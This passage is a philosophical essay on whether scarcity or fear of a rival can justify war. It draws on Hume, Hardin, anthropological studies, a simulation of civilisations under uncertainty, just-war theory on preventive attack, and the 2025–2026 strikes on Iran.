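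Hume allows governments more freedom than individuals. In *Of Political Society*, a later section of the same book, he says that nations can survive without dealing with one another, so justice between them is less necessary and less binding. A country may break a treaty if keeping it would harm either party "in a considerable degree", but only the most extreme necessity can excuse a private person for breaking a promise. He also thinks that justice spreads from families to nations as people find it useful to deal with one another. If so, two societies that have never had contact would have no rules of justice to suspend, and only humanity would restrain them.

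The argument from usefulness has a gap. Hume says a society about to perish has no greater evil to fear from violence and injustice. But two societies short of food may well have a greater evil to fear, because a war could destroy the food that would have saved one of them.

### Too little for two

Suppose A and B are equally strong and depend on the same stock of 10 units of food. Each needs 6 units to survive, so only one of them can. They can fight over the stock, or hold a fair lottery and let the winner take everything.

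| | War destroys 3 | War destroys 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left after a war | 7 | 5 |
| Outcome of a war | One survives, with 1 to spare | Both perish |
| Outcome of a lottery | One survives, with 4 to spare | One survives, with 4 to spare |

If a war destroys more than 4 units, both sides die, so the lottery is clearly better. If it destroys only 3, an agent that wants only to survive has less reason to prefer the lottery, because it has an even chance of living either way. The extra food left after a lottery helps the agent only if it might need a reserve later, for instance after another bad harvest.

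But if a war would destroy 3, the loser of the draw can either accept certain death or fight for an even chance of survival, so it will fight if it can. A and B both know this beforehand, so neither has much reason to hold the lottery. This commitment problem is unusually hard because no threat of punishment can deter a society that is about to die anyway. An enforcer would have to make fighting impossible, perhaps by disarming both sides before the draw.

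Could the loser's own decency hold it to the result? Let w again be the weight that it gives to the other side's welfare, and count each side's survival as 1. Then for the loser:

accepting = w; fighting = 0.5 + 0.5w

Accepting is better only if w is above 1, meaning the loser cares more about its rival than about itself. But if a war would destroy 5, fighting is worth 0, and any positive w makes accepting better. So a moderately decent society could keep the agreement when breaking it would ruin everyone, but not when breaking it might save its own people.

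The example assumes that a society dies unless it gets all 6 units. But if 6 units feed six million people, 10 units feed ten million of the two societies' twelve million, so both societies could survive with fewer members. That would still be a catastrophe, but if the shortage came slowly, rationing, emigration and lower birth rates could reduce the number of deaths.

Scarcity can also limit growth without threatening survival. If A and B each need 4 units, the stock of 10 is enough for both. A war that destroyed 3 would leave the winner with 7 instead of an equal share of 5. A society that wanted to expand might take that gamble, but one that wanted only to survive would be risking destruction for food it didn't need.

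Growth can turn the second kind of scarcity into the first. If both societies' needs rise by 5 per cent a year, they will outgrow the stock in less than five years. Liu's axiom that civilisations keep growing while matter stays constant implies that every civilisation will eventually face a similar shortage. But a society that foresees the shortage has time to slow its growth, and two societies that can count each other's people could agree to slow theirs together.

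### Is the boat full?

In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that rich countries already faced the first kind of scarcity. He compared each country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers. If the passengers take everyone in, the boat sinks and all 150 drown. Hardin would admit nobody, keep the ten empty places as a safety margin and watch for boarding parties. He used the comparison to oppose food aid and most immigration.

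His argument defends refusing help, and it would need further premises to support an attack. The passengers would need a reason to sink another boat, such as running out of water when the other boat has some. Keeping off boarding parties is closer to attack, but it is defence against people who are already climbing in.

By Hardin's own count, the boat could carry ten more people, but he would let them drown because crop disease or bad weather might one day use up the spare capacity. His worry isn't foolish, but it is about a future shortage, whereas Hume's argument was about people who were already starving.

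Other critics dispute that the comparison fits the world. In *Lifeboat Earth* (1975), the philosopher Onora O'Neill, then writing as Onora Nell, argued that if people have a right not to be killed unjustifiably, the rest of us have a duty to try to prevent famine deaths. She distinguished lifeboats with enough supplies for everyone from those without, and thought the Earth was still well supplied.

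Hardin's forecasts have also proved inaccurate. He took seven poor countries with a combined population of 210 million, growing by 3.3 per cent a year, and calculated that they would have 3.54 billion people after 87 years. He admitted that growth rates might change but expected them to fall much faster in the United States. At his rate, the seven countries would have had more than a billion people by 2023, but they had about 570 million, according to United Nations estimates. A country may still outgrow its resources one day, but a society that goes to war over a future shortage is relying on the same kind of forecast.

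Hardin also claimed that conscience would disappear from the lifeboat, because passengers who feel guilty can give up their places, but those who take them will feel no guilt. If he is right, scarcity could leave the world to ruthless people even if nobody abandoned their principles. But he is describing people whose conscience tells them to die for others. A passenger who refuses either to jump or to throw anyone overboard is no more likely to drown than the rest, unless the boat really is overloaded.

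### What people do when food runs short

*Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (Ember and Ember, 1992) tested whether shortages make societies fight more often. It started from a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies and generally left out those that an outside power had forced to stop fighting. Two coders independently read ethnographers' accounts of each society. They used a five-point scale to rate how often it went to war, and also judged whether droughts, floods or pests had unpredictably destroyed its food, or threatened to, over a 25-year period.

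*Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (Ember and Ember, 2004) found that, in societies without a state, the threat of such disasters and the frequency of war had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Together, the threat of disasters and teaching children to mistrust other people accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in war among all the societies, and 67 per cent among those without a state. The threat of disasters was about twice as strong a predictor as teaching mistrust.

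Chronic scarcity, such as hunger in the same months every year, did not predict war in Ember and Ember's study once the analysis allowed for the threat of disasters. But societies that remembered unpredictable shortages but had none in the 25 years studied fought as often as those that had just been through one. The victors almost always took land or other resources, even if they weren't short of anything at the time. Ember and Ember conclude that fear causes war more than hunger does, because people mostly fight to protect themselves against shortages they expect but can't predict.

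The correlation is impressive, but there are reasons for caution. War doesn't cause droughts, so the fighting is unlikely to have caused the disasters, though it could easily have caused the mistrust. Ember and Ember also chose to compare "no threat" with "some threat" after seeing a threshold in their data, which tends to make a relationship look stronger. And more than 70 per cent of the societies in the sample that nobody had pacified fought every year, so the study is better evidence of what makes war frequent than of what would make a peaceful society start one.

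Two later studies point the same way. In 2014 the economists Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann published an experiment with herders in southern Namibia, using a version of the joy-of-destruction game. Herders from an area with poorer grazing were more willing to destroy another person's money than those from an area with better grazing. Scarcity may therefore make people more spiteful as well as giving them more reason to take things, unless the two areas differed in some other relevant way. In 2016 Allen and his co-authors reported that skeletons of prehistoric foragers in central California had more wounds from sharp weapons in places where the land produced less food. We can't tell from the bones who attacked these people, or whether the attackers were hungry, frightened or angry.

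Scarcity can also bring people together. An article in Anthropology News reports that natural hazards and famine are associated with "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and punish people who break them. Tightness may be useful when a community has to cooperate to get through a bad year. *Our Better Nature*, related research from 2018, found some evidence that societies under such stress also share more food and labour between households. This does not contradict the evidence on war. The same project found that warfare also predicts tightness, and sharing food and punishing shirkers may make a community better at fighting its neighbours.

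If people fight because they fear an unpredictable shortage, a reliable promise of help should remove much of their reason to fight. Ember and Ember suggest that this is partly why disasters predict war less well among states, which can move surplus food to where the harvest has failed. They propose that countries worldwide agree in advance to help whichever of them is struck by disaster. Such an agreement resembles the lottery but is easier to keep, because a country with a good harvest can give some of it away and still survive.

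Hardin opposed almost exactly this proposal, a world food bank. He thought that governments that could rely on it would stop saving for bad years, and that their populations would grow until the shortages were worse. A promise of help could make countries less afraid now, but if Hardin is right, it could also give them more reason to fight later. Population growth has slowed since he wrote in 1974, which makes his argument look weaker now.

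War may also change the society that fights it. Ember and Ember found that societies with more war put more effort into making boys aggressive, and that societies that had been pacified for longer did this less. They believe that war causes this training, which unintentionally leads to more murder and assault at home. The statistical support for this sequence is thin, because the key differences only just passed a fairly lenient test. But if they are right, a decent society that attacks its neighbour for fear of famine may become less decent as a result.

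### When good civilisations can't be sure of each other

Uncertainty could drive an ethical society to attack even if it has plenty of food. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) uses a computer simulation to study when this would happen between two civilisations that cannot communicate.

Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets it see and strike farther. At each step, a randomly chosen civilisation may attack, make itself harder to observe or do nothing. An attack always succeeds if the target is weaker and within reach, and it sends the target back to the start of its development.

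Each civilisation knows its own strength and where the other is. It gets only imprecise readings of the other's strength, and only if the other is close enough. It can't be sure how fast the other will grow.

The model represents morality as a penalty for attacking. Being destroyed counts as −1. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1, because it would rather not destroy others. Kuusela and Roy assume that the weapon itself costs almost nothing by comparison.

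The civilisations also differ in how deeply they reason about each other. At level 0, a civilisation acts at random. At level 1, it chooses its best action but assumes that the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes that the other is a level 1 reasoner with its own aims and beliefs.

In the first experiment, Kuusela and Roy varied the cost of attacking. When attacking brought even a small reward, about half of all actions were attacks, nearly all by the stronger side. When attacking had even a small cost, very few actions were attacks. In further runs with a cost of zero, about a quarter were.

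According to the abstract, selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe. But the stronger side had usually weakened the other so much that it no longer posed a foreseeable threat, so fear was not the main reason for these attacks. The stronger side had nothing to gain or lose by attacking, so it did so on about half its turns, much as one might expect from an agent with no preference either way. A very slight reluctance to kill was enough to stop most of these attacks.

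The later experiments come closer to testing the effect of fear. In them, a strong civilisation sees a weaker one that may overtake it, and has to decide whether to destroy its rival while it still can. Kuusela and Roy call such an attack pre-emptive, but by the usual definition it is preventive.

| Strong civilisation | What it assumes about the weaker one | How often it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Acts at random | Always |
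| Selfish | Reasons, and is selfish | Always |
| Weakly universalist | Acts at random | More often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| Weakly universalist | Reasons, and is weakly universalist | Never |
| Weakly universalist | Reasons, and is equally likely to be selfish or weakly universalist | Up to about 23% of the time |

The third and fourth rows differ because a rival that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is stronger, while a universalist rival that reasons would not. It would count it as a moral loss to destroy somebody who could no longer threaten it. So despite the paper's title, thinking harder about the other side made universalist civilisations more peaceful, as long as they knew each other's values.

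The last row supports the claim that even good civilisations can attack when they are unsure of others' intentions. Both civilisations in that experiment were universalist, but neither knew that about the other. The stronger one attacked 14 to 23 per cent of the time when it was most confident that the other would overtake it, and never when it thought it would probably stay ahead. The weaker one, fearing such an attack, tried to hide its strength 31 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent when both knew each other's values.

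The margin of error on the attack rate is almost 25 percentage points either way, so no single figure is clearly different from zero. The pattern is more convincing than any one figure, because attacks appeared only where the strong side expected to be overtaken, and never when it knew its rival was universalist.

The model also makes attack unusually attractive by assuming that strikes and observations involve no delay, that a stronger attacker can't fail, and that no survivors or witnesses can punish it. Kuusela and Roy present this as a special case and acknowledge Korhonen's argument that real attackers would face delay, possible failure and the threat of punishment. Their results therefore show that doubt about a rival's values can be enough to make a fairly decent civilisation attack when attacking is safe, but not how often it would do so when attacking is dangerous.

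### Values with a price

It matters how decent the universalist civilisations are. They lose 0.1 by destroying another civilisation and 1 by being destroyed. If we ignore the model's discounting of later losses, such a civilisation should attack whenever doing so would cut its risk of destruction by more than 10 percentage points. The 0.1 loss reflects some concern for others, but few people would call a society good if it exterminated another to reduce its own risk of extinction from 15 per cent to 2 per cent.

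If the moral cost were higher, at 0.5, the civilisation would attack only if doing so cut its risk of destruction by more than 50 percentage points. At 1, where it counts the other's destruction as equal to its own, it would never gain by attacking. Kuusela and Roy's model requires the cost to be less than 1, so it assumes that every civilisation would destroy another to escape certain destruction. Their simulation explores when a civilisation with a given moral cost would attack.

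"Otherwise ethical" can also describe a society that rules some acts out, whatever the danger. Such a society could refuse to exterminate anyone but still defend itself by bombing missile sites, building shelters or fighting an invader. If disarming its rival is enough, it may give up very little by keeping the rule. A society might also rule out some acts but allow others when the danger is great enough, as Hume seems to do when he lets necessity override property but still asks what humanity permits.

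In ordinary times, the two kinds of society are hard to tell apart. Suppose that attacking could never have cut either society's risk of destruction by more than 1 percentage point. A society with a moral cost of 0.1 would have kept the peace throughout, and so would one that rules out extermination altogether. A neighbour could not tell from their records which of them would attack if the danger became much greater, and the societies themselves might not know. A long peace is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks, and even neighbours who had always behaved well would find it hard to remove the doubt that led Kuusela and Roy's civilisations to attack.

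A society that weighs the wrong of extermination against its own safety can also exterminate a rival by mistake. If its moral objection is outweighed only when attacking cuts the danger by more than 10 percentage points, it will attack when the true cut is 5 points but frightened leaders estimate 15. A society that rules out extermination won't make that mistake, but it will be destroyed if the danger is real and extermination is the only defence.

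## When is it permissible to attack before being attacked?

A society that rules out extermination still has to decide whether it may ever strike first. Under international law, a state may do so, if at all, only when an attack on it is about to begin. Many moral philosophers would allow a little more. They disagree about what the rival must have done, but few think the rival's ability to attack is enough to justify a first strike.

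### The law of self-defence

The usual legal standard for attacking first comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using in 1837 to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia crossed into the United States, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and that left it no choice of means and no time to deliberate. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal used this standard to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

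Read literally, the formula rules out nearly every military operation, since planning one takes deliberation. Israel's cabinet, for example, argued for weeks before it attacked Egypt in 1967. Lawyers therefore usually take Webster to mean that the enemy's attack must be imminent and that only force can stop it.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 may be stricter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. On one reading, a state has to wait until it is attacked; on another, it may act against an imminent attack, because "inherent" refers to the right that states already had in 1945, which allowed this. The dispute matters in practice because governments invoke Article 51 far more often than they used to, according to Better World Campaign,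 an American group that supports the UN.

Neither reading covers preventive war, which targets a more distant danger. McMahan calls its illegality uncontroversial in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). Dipert disagrees in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), arguing that the drafters could have made Article 51 the only exception for states acting alone but did not. Few lawyers go that far. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted strikes against imminent attacks but wanted states to bring more distant dangers to the Security Council, warning that allowing one state to act alone "is to allow all".

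Much of the argument is now about what "imminent" means. American and British government lawyers have argued that imminence depends partly on how likely and how large the attack would be, and on whether there will be another chance to prevent it. On this view, a distant attack can count as imminent if there may be no later chance to stop it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, no attack was near, but the reactor was about to start up, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive material. The Security Council still condemned the raid.

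### Fear of a growing neighbour

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held in 1539 that the only just cause for war is a harm already inflicted. In the passage McMahan quotes, Vitoria reasons that a prince may not draw his sword against his own subjects unless they have done wrong, and that he cannot have more authority over foreigners than over his own people.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, argued in 1598 that only a fool waits for the first blow, and that a ruler may act against a danger that is merely probable. He wanted the powers of Europe to check Spain and the Ottoman Empire before either became too strong to resist. Francis Bacon agreed in his essay *Of Empire* that "a just fear of an imminent danger" is a lawful cause of war. But he used "imminent" rather loosely, since he also told princes to make sure that no neighbour grew more able to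 harm them by gaining territory or trade.

Hugo Grotius, a Dutch lawyer, answered Gentili in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He denied that the mere possibility of suffering violence gives anyone a right to use it. He thought that complete security is impossible in human life, and that a state that fears its neighbour's power should rely on harmless precautions. It would need to be certain of the neighbour's intentions as well as its strength before attacking. Dipert reads this as permission for preventive war in the rare case of "moral certainty", which is less than mathematical proof but much more than fear.

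The commitment problem supports Gentili's case for attacking first, because a neighbour's good intentions may not last once it is strong. But it is also a reason to build fortresses and find allies, and Grotius could fairly ask why A should kill people who intend it no harm before trying these.

### Sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer looked for a standard between Gentili's and that of the *Caroline*. He thought a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that a rival shows an intent to injure it, the rival's active preparations make that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

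Walzer's example is the Six-Day War. Before it began, Egypt's leaders had talked of destroying Israel, massed troops and blocked Israeli ships. Walzer thought Israel was entitled to attack, even though Egypt's president may have hoped to win without a war. Under Walzer's test, a state may not attack a neighbour that is only growing stronger, because that neighbour has neither shown an intent to injure it nor actively prepared to do so. It also may not attack a neighbour that has a large army but no quarrel with it, because the intent is missing.

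In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban feared that preventive wars would become frequent and routine if every state had a general licence to attack distant threats. Most states with a serious rival could find grounds to use the licence. Each would know that its rival could too, which would give it more reason to strike first. Leaders would also misjudge the danger, or use the licence as a cover for conquest. Luban still allowed preventive attacks on "rogue states", by which he meant roughly those that combine a violent ideology with a record of aggression and a growing arsenal.

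Dipert tried to test this argument with computer simulations in which two players repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma. Some played tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, with a few accidental attacks and ceasefires added. Others also sometimes struck in advance when the opponent was about to attack, and occasionally when it wasn't. The preventive players often did better than plain tit-for-tat, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. But the destruction rose if much more than about 10 per cent of preventive attacks were mistaken.

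These results show that preventive attacks don't always make matters worse. They are a weak answer to Luban, because Dipert fixed the players' habits in advance, so no player became more nervous on learning that the other side believed in prevention. Dipert adds that a public promise never to strike first would encourage enemies to prepare right up to the moment they attack. This is plausible if nothing else deters them.

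Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 to allow preventive force but hold those who use it accountable. A state would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate after the attack. The attacker would have to pay compensation if the investigation found that the danger had not been real, and the states that had opposed action would be held accountable if it had been. If the Council was deadlocked, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

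This would make bluffing expensive. It would also slow an attack and warn the target. That might not matter for a threat ten years away, but it would for one that could be hidden in a tunnel next week. A powerful state might also refuse to pay.

### What has the rival done?

Even if nobody would abuse a right to strike early, an early strike might still be unjust to the people A would kill. McMahan's central question is what those people have done to become liable to attack, meaning that they have lost their right not to be attacked. If they are liable, an attack that is necessary and proportionate does not wrong them. He thinks people become liable by being responsible for a threat of wrongful harm.

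If the people A would kill are not liable, A can only plead necessity, which is much harder to establish. A wrongs its victims, owes compensation, and must save substantially more innocent people than it deliberately kills. It must also discount the lives it hopes to save by the chance that B would never have attacked. Suppose a strike is certain to kill 100,000 innocent people and would remove a 5 per cent chance that B will kill a million. On average it saves 50,000 people, half as many as it kills. If the chance were 20 per cent, it would save 200,000 on average, still only twice as many as it kills.

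A confident prediction that someone will do harm does not make him liable to attack. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Locking the boy away for life, which McMahan compares to quarantine, may be permissible, but it would wrong him because he has done nothing yet.

In one of his examples, a jealous and violent husband is holding his wife captive. He will leave for military service in two days, and she reasonably believes that he may kill her before then. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him in his sleep, but captivity together with the danger to her life would. His offence has to be connected to the danger, so cheating on his taxes would not count.

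In another example, you will soon be completely paralysed for a time, and your enemy's diary sets out how he will murder you in hospital. The police don't believe you. His planning makes him liable to attack. McMahan also considers a version without the diary, in which the enemy has only formed the intention and told you about it. McMahan thinks he is still liable, because his decision has put your life at much greater risk.

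In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan extends the argument to someone who is still considering whether to commit a murder. That person may raise the victim's risk of being murdered from almost nothing to 10 per cent. McMahan asks why the innocent person should have to bear that risk if now is the only chance to remove it. Killing the potential murderer denies him the chance to change his mind, but McMahan answers that nobody should have to run a high risk of being murdered to give him time to reconsider.

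Now apply these grounds to a B that has powerful missiles and has made no decision to use them.

| Possible ground for liability | What is missing if B is merely able to attack |
|---|---|
| An earlier offence linked to the danger | The offence, unless B broke an agreement by getting the missiles |
| Planning an unjust attack | The plan |
| Intending one | The intention |
| Considering one | Any such deliberation |
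| Making others believe it will attack | Any threat or bluff |

In practice, most general staffs keep plans for war with their neighbours. If that counted as considering an attack, nearly every armed state would be liable, including A. It makes more sense to distinguish planning how to fight if war comes from considering whether to start an unjust war, though spies may find it hard to tell them apart.

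The difficult case is one in which B has not yet decided to attack but later will. On McMahan's grounds for liability, A has almost nothing to hold against B today. B may have acquired its missiles knowing that it could one day misuse them, but the same is true of every other country with missiles. If that were enough for liability, most of the world's governments would be more liable to attack than the boy with the dangerous genes.

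### The people in the barracks

Even when B's leaders are liable, a preventive attack mostly kills soldiers on their bases, who may know nothing about their leaders' plans. In traditional just war theory, soldiers are legitimate targets because they pose a threat, but soldiers who haven't mobilised pose none. If soldiers were instead legitimate targets whenever there is a war, A's surprise attack would make its victims legitimate targets by starting the war that killed them. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy".

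In 2006 he thought that most soldiers in this position would have little or no liability, especially conscripts. In a later paper he is more permissive. He argues that unmobilised soldiers can be liable if they chose to join the army (even under some pressure), they would obey an order to fight, and their government will soon give them an unjust order to fight unless someone prevents it.

McMahan compares the soldiers to a careful driver whose car suddenly goes out of control through no fault of hers and heads for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian can save himself only by killing her, McMahan thinks he may, because she chose to do something with a small known risk of killing people. The soldiers' choice also carried a known risk, since armies often fight unjust wars and very few soldiers refuse to go.

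One may object that these soldiers are just unlucky in their government, since they may have enlisted for the same honourable reasons as the soldiers who are about to bomb them. McMahan replies that luck is only part of the explanation, because they also chose to join and would in fact obey. But obeying is something they would do and haven't done, and that was not enough to make the boy liable. McMahan's reply therefore depends mostly on their choice to enlist, which seems too slight a basis for holding a conscript liable when the alternative was prison.

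Some of the soldiers killed in a first strike would never have fought, because they would have been ill, refused or left the army. McMahan treats them like civilian hostages whom the enemy has dressed in uniform. The attacker has no reason to want them dead and need not intend their deaths, but he must count them as innocent when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

None of this justifies A in attacking a rival that is merely able to attack, because no unjust order to attack is coming. If such an order is coming, A still has to know about it. To show that this is hard to predict, McMahan points out that a state has many leaders with conflicting aims, and suggests checking how often last year's newspapers correctly predicted what governments would do.

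### How sure must the attacker be?

Dipert thinks the real issue is how well anyone can know about a threat, which writers on just war usually neglect when they ask whether the threat exists. In his view, imminence is only a useful sign of how well we know, because we tend to know more about next week than about next year, and waiting gives us time to correct mistakes. If A somehow knew for certain that B would launch a devastating and unjust attack in two years, and that waiting would lead to more deaths, the two years would make no difference to whether A may attack first.

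He would permit a preventive attack if the threat to the nation is grave, the enemy's attack will come and will be unjust, waiting would seriously increase the risk, and the nation has strong objective grounds for believing all this. The evidence has to make the threat "all but certain". The nation should also check how often the same sources have been right before. If friendly countries with their own intelligence services remain unpersuaded, that is evidence that its case is weaker than it thinks.

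Dipert also argues that satellites and intercepted messages can give a government better evidence of a future attack than earlier governments had of attacks that had already happened, when news came by a hand-carried letter that might be forged. This may be true of missiles and troops, but it is much less true of a decision that B's leaders have not yet made, which satellites cannot photograph.

His discussion of Iraq shows that the standard is demanding but can still fail. He thinks it was rational in 2003 to be morally certain that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it had none. But he doubts that such weapons would have been a grave enough threat to justify war, and he thinks the evidence on nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short of the standard.

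In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* (2023), Vergara proposes redefining a "pre-emptive" strike as one against a highly certain threat and a "preventive" strike as one against an uncertain threat. He compares a 5 per cent chance of attack in three days with a 95 per cent chance in ten years, where in both cases the threatened state must strike now or lose the chance to defend itself. He thinks a strike is more plausibly justified in the second case, and that people who focus on imminence rank the two cases in the wrong order.

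A defender of the imminence test could reply that a 5 per cent chance of attack doesn't meet it, because the test requires an attack that is about to happen. The ten-year example also assumes that nothing except an immediate strike will help. Governments can fall and rivals can sign treaties in ten years, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could rule all this out with 95 per cent confidence. Vergara accepts that such certainty may be impossible in practice.

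An intelligence service that is usually right can also be wrong about most of the rivals it accuses. Suppose that one rival in a hundred is planning an attack, and that A's service correctly identifies 90 per cent of attackers and 90 per cent of harmless rivals. Among 1,000 rivals, it will identify 9 of the 10 attackers but also accuse 99 of the 990 harmless ones. If A struck every rival the service accused, about 92 per cent of its strikes would hit a harmless one. To bring that down to Dipert's 10 per cent, the service could wrongly accuse only about one harmless rival in a thousand.

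Being certain that someone will do harm also does not make him liable to attack. The boy's future crimes are almost certain, but nobody thinks that this settles what we may do to him. To justify attacking first, A needs strong evidence of something for which B is responsible.

### If A may strike, may B?

A right to attack out of fear seems to undermine itself. Suppose state A may attack state B because B might attack it. A then might attack B, and believes it would be entitled to, so the same rule allows B to attack A. The rule would license both sides in a Hobbesian trap, where each attacks because it fears the other will.

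As McMahan recounts, the American case for invading Iraq relied on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive wars and its hostile rhetoric. One weakness, as critics observed, was that Iraq could have said much the same about the United States.

Hobbes would accept that both sides may strike, because he thought that nothing is unjust where there is no common power. This is consistent, since two people can both be free to take the last seat on a train. But such a freedom leaves even a harmless victim with no complaint, so it would excuse anything the attacker did without showing that a particular attack was justified.

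McMahan's account breaks the symmetry by counting only unjust threats as grounds for attack. If A and B are both peaceful but afraid, neither is liable to be attacked, so neither may strike. If A attacks on good but misleading evidence, it may be blameless, but it has still wronged B, and B may defend itself.

This settles which government has the right, but it doesn't help either of them find out. As McMahan says, citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the ones they pose are not. It is also unclear which side, if either, has the right when each begins preparing an attack only because the other has. If one side started this by bluffing, McMahan would hold it more responsible for the mistake. If neither bluffed, it is hard to see why either should have the better claim.

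The best reply seems to be to make the right to strike first depend on visible acts that a peaceful state can avoid. Suppose A may strike only if B has threatened war and then massed an invasion force on the border. A peaceful B can avoid meeting that condition, and A can see that B hasn't met it. B then has no reason to fear A's right, and A has no reason to fear that B will attack out of such fear, so the argument for mutual attack fails. Walzer's requirement of active preparation works this way, but a rule that allows strikes against mere capability cannot, because B would have to disarm to be safe.

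The reply works less well when offensive and defensive weapons look alike, as Jervis warned, or when B can attack within minutes and without visible preparation. A rule that protects peaceful states will then sometimes leave an innocent state open to attack.

### The attacks on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired hundreds of missiles in reply. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

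Israel told the Security Council that it had acted against an existential and imminent threat, and that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024 and supplied weapons to groups that attacked it. The United States claimed collective self-defence with Israel under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Iran called the attacks aggression in breach of Article 2(4), and invoked Article 51 to justify its own missile strikes.

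Israel's attack was not a first strike if Israel and Iran were already at war. But the two countries had last attacked each other directly in October 2024, and many international lawyers doubted that those attacks legally justified a new Israeli campaign eight months later.

Considered as a first strike, the attack fails the *Caroline* test. On the first day, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months or a year, so by his account Iran was not about to use one. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later, so there was still a choice of means. Israel's better argument, which it had also made about Osirak, was that it might not get another chance.

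On Dipert's test, the evidence was mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and well beyond what power stations need. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations. But in March the director of national intelligence of the United States, the attacker's closest ally, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the threat was hardly "all but certain".

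McMahan's account gives Israel a somewhat stronger case. Besides being able to attack, Iran had supported attacks on Israelis, and its leaders had called for Israel's disappearance for decades. Earlier offences like these can make a government liable if they are connected to the danger the attacker wants to remove. They would count against a commander who had ordered missile strikes, but they count far less against a conscript at a radar station, and not at all against the civilians among the roughly one thousand people Iranian authorities reported killed.

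The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran again called the attack unprovoked aggression. President Trump said he believed Iran was about to attack first, but Reuters reported that Pentagon officials had told congressional staff they had no intelligence of such a plan.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason. He said the American government expected Israel to attack and Iran to respond by hitting American forces, so it struck first to reduce its losses. In this account the Iranian attack was certainly imminent, which would satisfy a test based on time alone. But Iran would have been responding to an Israeli attack, so the American case for striking first was only as strong as Israel's case for attacking. If Israel had no right to attack, the United States was helping to create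 the danger from which it claimed to be defending itself.

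## Does the threat of extinction override the prohibition?

Suppose an attack by A would fail the ordinary tests because most of the people it would kill are not responsible for any wrongful threat and B is not about to attack. A's leaders might reply that nobody should have to keep a rule when their whole people could die as a result. Several philosophers accept a version of this reply for a community in extreme danger. But this reply is much harder to use in defence of destroying one people to save another, because anyone who cared equally about the two would need some further reason to save one by destroying the other.

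### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a state may deliberately kill innocent people in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be close and exceptionally terrible, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people, and there must be no other way to stop it. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it had hardly any allies against Nazi Germany. He thinks the emergency had passed long before most of the bombs fell.

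Benbaji (2010) explains in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Walzer's argument would apply even if the Germans had obeyed every rule of war, because the regime they would have imposed after winning made the danger so terrible.

Walzer thinks the civilians in those cities kept their rights. He says that such rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so leaders who order the killing do wrong even if they ought to order it. This apparent contradiction makes some sense if the victims still have a claim to an apology or compensation, which people who were liable to attack would not have. A state that exterminated a people could never meet that claim, because nobody would be left to receive either.

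The exception does not obviously cover a first strike. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists Walzer's conditions: a state must be the victim of aggression, be about to lose the war, and face a catastrophe if it loses. If A is still at peace, it meets neither of the first two. A could argue that it will have no chance to save itself later, but that would extend the exception from states that are losing a war to states that fear one, and most armed states have feared a war at some time.

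*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether our enemies could use the exception too. In principle, Walzer's conditions exclude an aggressor, but two frightened states may each believe the other is the aggressor.

In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu objects that Walzer should not reserve the idea of supreme emergency for intentional killing. Neu thinks leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to order an attack that they know will kill innocent people. A therefore can't avoid the problem by aiming only at B's missiles if it knows the blast will kill people nearby.

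### Why may a community do what a person may not?

Walzer accepts that a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life. He thinks communities have larger rights in an emergency, but finds the difference hard to explain. He suggests it may only be a matter of numbers, since a nation contains many people and might save itself by killing fewer. But that would give large nations more freedom to kill than small ones, and he doubts that they have it.

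Benbaji uses an objection from the philosopher Daniel Statman to show that Walzer's exception depends little on the number of lives saved and lost. In the example, a small, decent state can prevent its own extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction against a large, aggressive one. Most people who accept Walzer's exception would allow this even if it killed more innocent people than it saved, so the exception isn't simply a case of choosing the lesser evil.

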